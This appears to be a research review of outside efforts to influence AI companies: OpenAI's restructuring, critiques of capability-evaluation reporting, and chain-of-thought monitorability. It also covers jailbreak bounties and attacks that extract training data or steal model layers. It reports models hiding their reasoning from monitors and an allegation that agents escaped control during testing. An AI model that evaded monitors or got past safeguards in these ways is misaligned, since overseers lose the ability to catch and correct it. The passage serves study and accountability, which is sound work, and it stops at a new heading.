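The 2023 letter offers some evidence for this. That April, twelve members of the European Parliament, including the two leading its work on the EU's AI Act, cited it in their own letter. They thought parts of it were alarmist but agreed that powerful AI needed political attention. They promised rules for general-purpose models and asked for an international summit. Britain held one in November 2023, and the next one produced the Seoul commitments. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models.

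The legislators named the letter, so they clearly knew about it, but how much it changed is harder to tell. ChatGPT had become very popular a few months earlier, and EU governments had already proposed rules for general-purpose AI in December 2022. The letter probably drew attention to a debate that would have happened anyway.

There is less evidence that the 2025 statement had an effect. A commenter on plex's post *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025) quoted a survey in which 64 per cent of respondents opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, and only 5 per cent supported fast, unregulated development. But the comment appeared the day after the statement, so the survey measured opinions people already held. California had enacted SB 53 three weeks before the statement, and New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June. Neither limits how capable a company's models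 may be. In 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, but too much else had happened by then to attribute this to the statement.

### OpenAI's plan and its charitable purpose

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, not to "the private gain of any person". OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million in donations, far less than it needed, and in 2019 it set up a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. Investors' profits were capped, and anything above the cap belonged to the nonprofit.

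In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control. The subsidiary would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. The nonprofit would receive shares and pay for charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that investors and staff wanted the ordinary shares its competitors could offer. Some investors could get their money back with interest if OpenAI failed to simplify its structure.

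Not for Private Gain's *An Open Letter* (2025), dated 17 April, asked the attorneys general of Delaware and California to stop this. The signatories included former OpenAI employees, law professors and the Nobel laureates Hinton, Joseph Stiglitz and Oliver Hart. Their legal argument has four steps:

1. A charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them.
2. OpenAI's purpose is to make AGI benefit everyone. Building AGI is only a means to that end.
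3. Under a 1991 Delaware decision, *Oberly v. Kirby*, the people who run a charity with a specific purpose have a special duty to advance it, and the charity has no power to do something that clearly threatens that purpose.
4. Control of a leading AI company serves OpenAI's purpose better than any sum of money could, so giving up control threatens the purpose at any price.

The signatories compared the last step to a hypothetical nonprofit for safe nuclear technology selling its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 to fund other charitable work.

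OpenAI's best counterargument is that a nonprofit without capital can't do much about a technology that richer companies are building. In May OpenAI (2025) told California's attorney general that it had changed its structure to pursue its mission against intense competition from companies focused on private gain. The signatories accepted that being competitive might help the mission indirectly. But they thought this argument assumed that humanity was better off if OpenAI reached AGI first, and that the main reason to believe so was the nonprofit control OpenAI wanted to remove. They also pointed out that the board could already consider investors' interests when that served the mission.

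### What the attorneys general could do

Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, is the state's chief legal officer and represents the beneficiaries of nonprofits incorporated there. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, supervises charities that hold assets or do business in the state, wherever they are incorporated. Either could have asked a court to stop the restructuring, so OpenAI needed both to agree not to object. The December plan would also have removed most of their authority over the business, because generally only shareholders can sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its purpose.

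On 5 May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. OpenAI (2025) said it decided this after hearing from "civic leaders" and talking to both attorneys general. The subsidiary would still become a public benefit corporation, and the profit caps would end. The board's chair, Bret Taylor, called the new plan "extremely close" to the existing structure, and Altman said investors were happy to keep funding the company, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI to File Scaled-Back Restructuring That Keeps Nonprofit in Charge*.

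A week later, the campaigners' letter Not for Private Gain (2025) told the attorneys general that the plan was "identical in most respects" to the old one. It argued that the nonprofit's control might mean only the right to elect directors, who by default would have to weigh profit against the mission no matter who elected them. It also said that only significant shareholders could enforce the mission in court, and that there was no reported case of one trying. The campaigners wanted the new company's certificate of incorporation to put the mission first, and the nonprofit to have the power to dismiss the company's directors and executives, or an equally strong means of enforcement.

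### The conditions of October 2025

The attorneys general negotiated for almost six more months before both announced on 28 October that they would not object. OpenAI had made 20 concessions. Not for Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the result with the earlier versions:

| Safeguard | Before | December 2024 plan | October 2025 outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission comes before profit | Yes | No | Only in safety and security decisions |
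| Nonprofit control | Full control of management | None | Appoints and can dismiss directors, approves safety and security decisions |
| Nonprofit governs AGI | Yes | No | No |
| Promise to stop competing with, and help, a safety-conscious project that is close to AGI | Yes | Not mentioned | Yes, but not in the certificate of incorporation |
| Nonprofit's financial stake | About 2 per cent, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly 9 to 19 per cent | 26 per cent, plus a right to more shares if the company grows enough |

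The most important conditions concern the Safety and Security Committee, which oversees how OpenAI develops and releases its models. California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) contains these terms:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. Its chair, initially Zico Kolter, may not be a director of the company but can attend its board meetings and see what its directors see.
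- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release, even if the model is within the company's own risk thresholds.
- The company's directors must consider only the mission in safety and security matters, and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- A contract gives the committee an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security. The nonprofit has to tell Bonta before making any material change to the committee's authority.

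The committee already had much of this power. Under the memorandum, it "has and will continue to have" authority to halt releases, and its other powers come from a nonpublic board resolution from September 2024. The attorneys general added legal protection, because OpenAI can no longer weaken the committee without notifying them and risking a court case.

### Separating the letter from other pressures

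The attorneys general are the most likely cause of OpenAI's change of plan. Jennings opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter. Bonta describes an investigation of a year and a half in the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025). Jennings's office attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the two attorneys general. Officials, like campaigners, have a reason to claim credit, but OpenAI also named the attorneys general.

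The letter's timing is also consistent with it having influenced OpenAI, and Fortune reported that the organisers sent it to the nonprofit's board as well. OpenAI did not mention the letter, though some signatories may have been among the "civic leaders" it referred to. But eighteen days is a short time to redesign a company worth $300 billion, so OpenAI had probably begun to reconsider before the letter arrived.

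The campaigners may have had more influence on the October conditions. They had asked for a duty to put the mission first, which they got for safety and security, and for a nonprofit power to dismiss directors, which the nonprofit now shares with other shareholders. They also got a renewed promise to help a safer competitor. The conditions match their requests fairly closely, but Jennings had hired outside lawyers and an investment bank who could have spotted the same gaps. The campaigners failed to save the profit caps or the nonprofit's right to govern AGI, which mattered most to investors.

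Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was pressing it for his own reasons. He had sued over its move away from its nonprofit origins, and in February 2025 he led a $97.4 billion bid for the nonprofit's assets. That month the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was considering special voting rights for the nonprofit to fend off a hostile takeover. So two months before the letter, OpenAI already had a reason unrelated to safety to keep the nonprofit in charge. Fortune (2025) listed the lawsuit among the pressures behind the May decision, along with regulators, safety advocates and competitors. In May 2026 a jury found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose, according to Fortune (2026).

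Other campaigners had been lobbying Bonta. The consumer group Public Citizen wrote to him about OpenAI in January 2024, and a coalition of Californian nonprofits later joined in. Bracy (2026) claims success for that effort in the headline *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*. The campaigns may have helped persuade Bonta to investigate, but they overlapped too much for outsiders to measure what each achieved.

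All these campaigners had an advantage over the people who called for a pause, because OpenAI could not safely complete its plan without two officials' consent, while no official had comparable power over the training of new models.

### The argument that the control is only formal

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) reported. The board tried to assert itself in November 2023 by dismissing Altman, but staff and investors revolted, and he was back within days. That episode tends to support Weissman's view, since the board had full legal control at the time and still could not enforce its decision.

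Not for Private Gain considered the outcome a substantial improvement on the December plan, though still contrary to OpenAI's mission. It identified several weaknesses:

- All but one of the nonprofit's directors also sat on the company's board, so the nonprofit was largely supervising itself. These directors must take annual training on their separate duties, but the company's own compliance officer helps to provide it.
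- Other shareholders can dismiss directors by a two-thirds vote, up to a third of the board in any year. They could use this against directors who take the mission too seriously.
- The nonprofit gets its extra shares only if the company's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The people who can stop a release therefore have a financial reason to let it go ahead.

Even so, this was partial adoption rather than a symbolic response, because the committee's approval right and the duty to ignore profit in safety decisions are legally binding and were not in the December plan.

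### The arrangement in late 2026

OpenAI has met at least one condition that is easy to check. By October 2026 the nonprofit needed a second director who was not on the company's board, and in September it appointed Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher. The *OpenAI Report Card*, a hostile review by campaigners, dismisses this as the bare minimum because the other nine of the 11 directors still sit on both boards. But OpenAI could have met the condition by moving an existing director off the company's board. Instead it added someone with relevant expertise, as Not for Private Gain had urged in November 2025, though the uproar over the Hugging Face attack in July may have influenced that choice more.

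There is no public evidence that the safety committee has ever stopped a release. In late September OpenAI scrapped the release of a new Astra model that "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorisation (Parks, 2026, *OpenAI scraps release of new 'Astra' model over safety concerns*), but it is unclear whether the committee was involved. Power over releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because the models were still being tested, but the committee's broader duty to oversee development did cover those tests.

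The campaigners' review also claims that OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, just before the attack. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported this too, but OpenAI disputes it and says the team still exists.

Both attorneys general have since turned to stronger tools. Delaware served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*). In November California sued the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, and the company. Its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing and refused to give investigators the details. In 2025 OpenAI had agreed to regular meetings that would give Bonta's office "timely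 information about its operations". If the allegation is true, he did not learn what he needed to know from those meetings. The suit relies on unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which California could have used against a company with no charitable purpose.

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, days before news that 42 state attorneys general were investigating it, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026). The Foundation is now the largest charity in the United States, with $167 billion, according to a New York Times report relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). A special class of stock lets the Foundation keep choosing the company's directors even if it sells all its ordinary shares. Its board can give up that stock, and nine of the board's 11 members are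 also directors of the company.

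## Published critiques of how companies test for dangerous capabilities

Researchers who publicly critique a developer's model cards cannot block a release or a restructuring, and the company is free to ignore their arguments. Their main complaint since 2024 has been that developers report a model's score on a test for dangerous capabilities without explaining what score would have counted as dangerous, or why. Without that explanation, outsiders cannot check the company's conclusion that the model is safe enough.

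Developers have since added a lot of detail to their cards but have mostly not closed this gap. They responded more fully to a 2025 paper about models' written reasoning, but company staff had co-written that paper with outsiders, and its request was easier to meet.

### A laboratory test that o1-preview did not fail

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview and rated its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk as "medium". This meant that the model could help trained experts plan an attack but could not give a novice much help. OpenAI's framework at the time allowed it to release a model rated medium without special measures, but it could not release one rated "high" until safeguards reduced the risk.

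OpenAI ruled out "high" on the grounds that making such a weapon takes hands-on laboratory skills "that the models cannot replace". It released the model before finishing a practical laboratory test it was developing with Los Alamos National Laboratory, and relied instead on three multiple-choice tests. One was ProtocolQA, the test of faulty laboratory procedures that METR later discussed in its review of gpt-oss-120b. The final version of o1-preview scored 81 per cent. The researchers who built the test reported that human experts who could search the internet scored about 79 per cent. OpenAI's card included GPT-4o's score (57 per cent) but left out the human figure, so readers could not see that the model had caught up with the experts.

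In *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (November 2024), Righetti explained why o1-preview's ProtocolQA result could not support OpenAI's conclusion. A test can rule out a danger only if it is clearly easier than the dangerous task and the model clearly fails it. ProtocolQA is probably easier than coaching a novice through real laboratory work, but o1-preview did not fail it. That doesn't prove the model was dangerous, since someone can pass a written driving test and still be unable to drive, but it does mean OpenAI needed other evidence.

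The other two tests provided little. On a test of unpublished laboratory know-how, a near-final version of the model scored 69 per cent, and OpenAI gave no expert score for comparison. On a test about copying and combining pieces of DNA it scored 39 per cent against 60 for experts, which was a clear gap. But the experts had used specialised software that the model did not get, and could work through each problem in steps. (The US government's AI safety institute later gave o1-preview such software and found no clear effect, which counts in OpenAI's favour.)

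Righetti also doubted that a model's score alone is a good guide to what a person could do with the model's help. OpenAI had found that novices answering an earlier set of long biology questions scored 20 to 30 per cent with the internet alone and 50 to 70 per cent with help from GPT-4o. In a later card, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o itself scored around zero on what seem to be similar questions.

### What changed in OpenAI's later cards

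Righetti credited OpenAI with publishing more than its competitors, which was what made the criticism possible. The post contains no formal list of demands, but its complaints amount to these requests:

- give expert scores for every test;
- report results for the version of the model that people will actually use;
- test the model with the tools that a user could connect to it;
- estimate how far the scores might rise as people learn to use the model better, as Anthropic had done for Claude 3;
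- use harder and more realistic tests.

OpenAI does not appear to have replied publicly. The next month, it kept the medium rating in its system card for the full o1 model, with almost the same explanation.

OpenAI's April 2025 system card for o3 was better. OpenAI had made ProtocolQA harder and more realistic by requiring the model to write its own answer instead of picking one, and it now compared several scores with those of experts. It also warned that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to help novices, which is a rough forecast of the kind Righetti had wanted.

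These changes match Righetti's criticism fairly well, but there is little evidence that it caused them. OpenAI made them five months later and credited nobody, and any company whose model scores 81 per cent on a multiple-choice test has its own reasons to want a harder one. The outcome is partial adoption, which Righetti may have influenced.

### Scores without explanations at three companies

Better comparisons made the missing threshold more obvious. In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman reviewed the latest evaluation reports from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. In AI Lab Watch's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, he argued that many of the results looked strong and that the companies usually didn't explain why they thought these results indicated safety.

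OpenAI judged that o3 fell short of the "high" threshold despite its strong biology results, but did not say what result would have changed that judgment. Google published Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on six multiple-choice tests without human scores for comparison. Anthropic published a "threshold" for many of its tests but rarely explained what crossing one would mean, and Stein-Perlman thought two of the thresholds were absurd. Reports on hacking had similar problems. For one set of exercises, Anthropic said only that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than an earlier model.

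He also suspected that the companies were getting weaker performance from their models than a determined user would. Anthropic had measured Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on part of a test of AI research skills, while METR had measured the same model at 0.51. Anthropic cautioned that its scores were not directly comparable with METR's. Google first reported about 0.15 on its only test of this kind, then about 0.72 after recalculating the score to allow the model several attempts.

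Stein-Perlman asked the companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which he thought should be easy. He also wanted better elicitation and some form of hard accountability, which he admitted would take more resources. None of the three companies appears to have answered him publicly. That summer, OpenAI's invited reviewers asked for several attempts in every evaluation, and the company declined.

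Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro came closest to what he asked for. Google gave reasons for its conclusions, but readers also need to know which test results would persuade it that a model has reached a capability threshold.

For biology, the complaint soon became partly outdated. Within months, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI were all saying that their strongest models might have dangerous biological abilities, as Stein-Perlman reported in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. A company that assumes its model is dangerous has to show that its safeguards work rather than that the model's score is low, and this raises new questions about evidence. The critics can't take much credit for this shift, since the models had become more capable and the old tests could no longer give reassuring results.

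### STREAM, a checklist for reporting tests

In August 2025 the critics turned their complaints into a reporting standard, *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025). It lists 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks, based largely on an earlier checklist by Righetti. Its authors came from METR, SecureBio, Stanford and the research organisation GovAI, and they revised their draft after comments from 23 experts, some of them at AI companies. A report earns one point for each criterion it meets in full and half a point for each it meets in part.

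The criteria cover what each test is for, how it was built and graded, how the testers drew out the model's abilities, how the model and humans scored, and how the company reached its verdict. A company should give at least one sample question for each test. To get full credit for explaining a test, it must state which scores would indicate that a dangerous ability is present or absent, and whether it chose those scores before running the test. In one example of a good answer, a developer states beforehand that a score under 60 per cent, the level of a science undergraduate, would be strong evidence against expert-level troubleshooting skills, while a higher score would only lead to more testing.

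Companies reasonably worry about publishing such details, because a sample question could teach someone something dangerous. STREAM lets them black out the sensitive parts, or have an independent body see the details and vouch for them. McCaslin and colleagues also tried to limit the work required, and found that a few sentences are enough to meet many of the criteria.

STREAM measures only the quality of reporting. A company could follow it perfectly and still run poor tests, though its reports would give outsiders the information they need to notice.

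Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to the spring 2025 reports on o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one company met 16 of 23 criteria fully or in part, but no report came near that total for any single test. OpenAI's best-reported test was ProtocolQA, where it at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria. Anthropic's best was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

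Two of their examples show how much a missing detail can matter. When they added published expert scores to Google's chart, they found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had beaten the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. On one test the comparison is loose, because the experts had faced a harder version. OpenAI had reported that o3 and the older o1 both scored 59 per cent on a virology test, using a format with one correct answer per question. In the harder format that SecureBio, the test's developer, later recommended, o3 scored 44 per cent and o1 scored 35. OpenAI could not have followed a recommendation that came later, but its readers had no way of knowing that the easier format might understate progress.

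All three reports fell short on seven criteria. This is how the companies stood on the requests that the critics made most often:

| Request | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare scores with human experts | On several tests | On several tests | Not for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| State what scores would be dangerous | Has internal thresholds, unpublished in August 2025 | Published for many tests, mostly unexplained | Argued its verdicts in November 2025, without a full set of test thresholds |
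| State what combination of results would change the verdict | No | No | No |
| Give a sample question | No | No | No |
| Describe elicitation in full | No | No | No |

The last three rows describe the spring 2025 reports, which all came out before STREAM, so they provide a baseline but can't show whether the standard has influenced anyone. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams and invited objections, which they considered before finalizing the scores. This gave the companies a good opportunity to adopt the checklist, but no major developer seems to have publicly committed to it.

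Nobody appears to have published a similar item-by-item check of the 2026 cards, and the evidence for that year is more general. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first on risk assessment because of its broader set of tests and its use of outside testers. But more tests don't necessarily mean clearer thresholds. Anthropic relied on a staff survey in its February 2026 risk report, which suggests that unclear thresholds were still a problem, though in a new form.

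### Whether a company could state a threshold honestly

In the companies' defence, no score on these tests marks the point where a model becomes dangerous. A commenter on Righetti's post, who had built a rival laboratory test called BioLP-bench, pointed out that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o scored 48 and 53 per cent on ProtocolQA but 7 and 17 per cent on BioLP-bench. The tests measure roughly the same skill, yet GPT-4o scored only slightly higher than Claude on one and more than twice as high on the other, so it would be rash to base a release decision on either test alone.

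Epoch AI, a research group, concluded in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* that existing tests can show that AI-assisted biological attacks are plausible, but not much more. Epoch thought that Anthropic was largely justified in tightening its safeguards on that evidence and that better answers may need harder tests. Benchmarks made up about 40 per cent of Anthropic's biological evaluations, half of OpenAI's and 80 per cent of Google DeepMind's, so more complete reporting of benchmark scores would have helped readers most in Google DeepMind's case.

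This defence justifies using judgement, but not leaving it unexplained. Reed and colleagues accept that companies may prefer a holistic decision, and ask only for an indicative set of results that would suggest a higher risk, which the company could revise later. A company that can't name any such result has a more serious problem than incomplete reporting. OpenAI already has thresholds like these but keeps them private, as METR found when it asked for clear criteria.

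### The position paper on written reasoning

In July 2025, a month before STREAM, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), a paper on monitoring models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. They called such monitoring a new but fragile opportunity, because a model may stop revealing its intentions in its reasoning if its developer changes how it trains or designs the model. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can catch the model doing something wrong. They also recommended that developers measure monitorability and report the results.

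More than half of the paper's authors worked for OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and a DeepMind co-founder, Shane Legg. Others came from UK AISI, METR, Apollo Research and Redwood Research. Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever endorsed the paper. No critique of evaluation reports had nearly as much support inside the companies.

The industry took up the request to measure how well models' written reasoning can be monitored. That October, *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposed ways to check, using few resources, whether the reasoning is legible and whether it covers what the model needed to work out. The following January, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, recommended in its *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that companies run standard tests of monitorability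 once these exist and report the results in model cards "as appropriate". It also advised them, other things being equal, not to train written reasoning to "look nice".

OpenAI did the most. In December 2025, five months after the position paper, *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues) presented a set of tests and a single measure for comparing models. The company released most of the test data the following April (Guan and colleagues, 2026, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*). In May it disclosed that it had accidentally graded some written reasoning during training, which affected models already in public use, according to a statement shared by OpenAI's president (Brockman, 2026). Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake.

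In March 2026 OpenAI described its models' reasoning as generally easy to monitor, but by November it was much less optimistic. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, looked at two warning signs: how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning, and how well it can control what it writes. Models that were better at predicting text after their basic training were also better at reasoning without writing, and some changes to a model's architecture also improved this ability. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could increase a model's control over what it writes. Both signs are imperfect, but the researchers concluded that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as companies make them more intelligent.

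This finding was awkward for OpenAI to publish, because the company has used written reasoning to argue that its models are safe. The position paper had called for publishing such findings.

### Astra and the British findings

Measuring monitorability is easier than preserving it. At the start of September 2026, The Information reported that OpenAI was using a technique that would make models reveal less of their thinking. In *Red Alert*, Marcus (2026) criticised the company by quoting the position paper, which two of its leading researchers had signed. The dispute centred on Astra, which appeared to do less of its reasoning in visible text. As Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Pachocki had co-written the request that developers report this, and the EU code of practice now has companies send such reports to the AI Office.

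In *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, warned against a race to build AI that cannot be monitored, and called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. He has more direct ways to slow such a race than writing an essay, at least at his own company. His call for coordination resembles the response Google's chief executive gave to the pause letter in 2023. OpenAI has not shown publicly how much weight it gave monitorability when it designed Astra.

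On 2 December 2026 UK AISI published findings from its pre-release tests of frontier models. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. In May AISI had judged that existing oversight methods largely worked well, though it listed more than twenty ways they could fail. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each reported that a recent flagship model was less monitorable than its predecessors, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (凤凰网科技, 2026), which adds that AISI still considers monitoring useful.

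Three days later, *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) asked every frontier developer to publish a comparison of how well its models predict text and how much they can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI had done in November. The post also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic are both discussing how to move beyond monitoring written reasoning. Doing so may be prudent if the method is failing anyway, but it would also give the companies less reason to protect the method.

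The position paper led developers to adopt some of its recommendations. They now measure monitorability and sometimes publish unfavorable results, a stronger response than Righetti or Stein-Perlman got to their criticism of thresholds. But there is little public evidence that any developer has given up a more capable design to keep a model monitorable.

### Insiders, outsiders and people who were both

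The simplest explanation for the difference is that the insiders could carry out their own recommendations. Pachocki and Bowen Baker, both of OpenAI, co-wrote the position paper and *Monitoring Monitorability*. Righetti and Stein-Perlman, as outsiders, had to hope that someone inside a company would read their posts and have the time and authority to act on them.

But this also weakens the case that the paper caused anything. Baker and other OpenAI researchers had published a study on monitoring written reasoning in March 2025, four months before the paper came out, and OpenAI might well have built its tests without it. The paper may have publicly recorded what safety staff at several companies already wanted to do, and may mainly have given them a shared agenda and an argument to use with their managers.

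The requests also differed, which probably matters more than who made them. If a company publishes the score at which it would call a model dangerous, anyone can catch it breaking its word, whereas publishing a measurement of monitorability commits it to nothing about its next model. Effort can't be the obstacle, since a threshold takes a few sentences to write and OpenAI's measurements took months of research. The response to STREAM supports this reading, because company staff had commented on it and many of its criteria were easy to meet, yet this did not lead to a public promise to use it. The insiders also had the least visible success with the one part of their own request that would have constrained a company, letting monitorability influence how it builds models.

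Joint authorship may have softened the paper's recommendations. Staff at competing companies had to agree on the text, and almost any employer could accept the phrase "consider the impact". Stein-Perlman could call a threshold absurd without embarrassing any colleagues.

AI companies also hire some of their critics, so outsiders can become insiders. When the position paper appeared, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang worked at UK AISI and Mikita Balesni worked at Apollo Research. All three later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in autumn 2026. Hiring critics is perhaps the most direct way for a company to take in outside criticism, since they bring their expertise and can change the work from within. Korbak is an author of OpenAI's November study, which includes a note that he did the work while at the company.

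Hiring critics leaves fewer researchers outside the companies and gives anyone who hopes to be hired a reason to avoid offending developers. No one can say how much criticism has gone unwritten for that reason. A critic employed by a developer also depends on its goodwill even more than an invited reviewer does.

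## Bounties, reported flaws and legal protection for outside testers

Developers have fixed most of the well-documented flaws that let outside researchers get past a model's safeguards, in one case within a working day. A company can ignore an argument about its thresholds for years, but these flaws are harder to ignore because the researcher can repeat the bypass on request and intends to publish it. Developers have been slower to promise not to sue or ban people who look for flaws, and they have seldom changed the procedures that let the flaws through.

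### From private report to publication

AI researchers borrowed their way of reporting flaws from software security. Someone who finds a flaw checks that it is real and repeatable, then reports it privately to the developer, who by convention has 90 days to fix it. The finder then publishes the flaw, usually whether or not the fix is finished.

This gives the developer an unusually clear task. The report contains the steps that make the model fail, so an engineer can run them before and after the repair to check whether it worked. It also comes with a date after which anyone could copy the attack. The critics who wanted clear thresholds for dangerous capabilities had no such deadline.

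Language models are harder to repair than most software, though, because when an attack makes a model reveal a secret, there is no single faulty line of code to correct. Developers therefore tend to block the attack with a filter outside the model or a restriction on the service, and a slightly different attack may still work.

### Two flaws in commercial models

Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, which can include people's private details. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that made OpenAI's ChatGPT recite memorised text, even though its training as a helpful assistant had seemed to prevent this. Under the attack, ChatGPT produced memorised text 150 times as often as in normal use. For $200, the researchers recovered more than ten thousand passages, which they confirmed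 by finding the same text in nine terabytes of material from the web.

The researchers discovered the flaw on 11 July, told OpenAI on 30 August and gave it 90 days before publishing in late November. Waiting was somewhat risky because several other people had noticed the same odd behaviour in early August, though they hadn't realised that the output was training data. Most of the researchers worked at Google DeepMind, a competitor of OpenAI, but anyone with an account could check their result.

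Soon after publication, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to refuse the kind of request the attack relied on. The researchers had already warned, in a blog post accompanying the paper, that blocking their attack would be easy but would not fix the underlying problem, which was that the model had memorised the text. They were right, and a later version of the paper describes a second way of getting training data out of ChatGPT.

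A language model consists of layers of numbers, and developers keep both the numbers and the size of the layers secret. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024), several of the same people then recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models by sending them ordinary paid queries, at a cost of less than $20. They also worked out the exact width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a more recent model, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost under $2,000, but they did not extract it. They saw no immediate practical harm in the layers they had taken, though nobody had previously stolen any precise information about the inside of a commercial model.

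This time OpenAI was involved from early on. It permitted the attack on its models and confirmed the results, and one of the paper's authors worked there. The researchers deleted the data afterwards and, at OpenAI's request, left the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo out of the paper. They also warned every other service they knew to be vulnerable. Google changed its service first and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, according to the researchers' web page, also called *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The researchers published the paper that month.

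Carlini and colleagues, who include an OpenAI employee, report that both companies changed their services in response to the attack. The changes also resemble defences that the paper proposes. Together, these facts are strong evidence that the attack led to the changes. The changes had a drawback, because the simplest defence was to restrict features that some customers used for legitimate work. They also made the attack harder or more expensive, but not impossible.

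### Paying people to defeat safeguards

Software companies have long paid bounties for reports of security flaws. OpenAI started a programme in April 2023 that paid between $200 and $20,000, and in March 2025 it raised the maximum to $100,000. But the programme excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards.

Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks in August 2024. It offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, which it defined as a technique that consistently bypasses the safeguards across a wide range of topics. To pass Anthropic's test, the technique had to get the model to answer a set number of harmful questions. At first, only invited researchers could take part, through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programs for other organizations.

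The programme tested classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block dangerous requests or answers. In the first round, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more testing a prototype over two months, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. However, the prototype refused too many harmless questions and needed too much computing power for everyday use. Anthropic built a lighter version and opened it to the public for a week in February 2025. Of the 339 people who took part, four got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid out $55,000 and described the successful strategies in general terms.

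That May, the company offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an unreleased update to its classifiers. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* explains that the classifiers were part of the stronger protections its safety framework would require for more capable models. Later that month, it released Claude Opus 4 with those protections. The bounty hunters therefore tested the classifiers before that release, whereas METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports only after the models were released.

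OpenAI offered similar sums in July 2025 for its ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. It promised $25,000 to the first person to get answers to ten questions about biological and chemical dangers with a single jailbreak, and $10,000 to the first team to do so with several. OpenAI repeated the offer for GPT-5 a few weeks later. It chose participants from applicants and required them to sign a nondisclosure agreement covering their prompts, the model's answers, their findings and their messages with the company.

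OpenAI doesn't appear to have published how many people took part, whether anyone won, or what it changed as a result. The good reasons for keeping a working jailbreak for biological weapons secret don't apply to the number of participants. Without published results, nobody outside the company can tell whether the bounty improved anything.

Even a well-run bounty covers only the problems that the company asks about. Anthropic and OpenAI paid only for findings on whether their safeguards would stop someone seeking help with a weapon, so a researcher who thought either company was guarding against the wrong danger could not submit that criticism.

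### What government testers found in 2025

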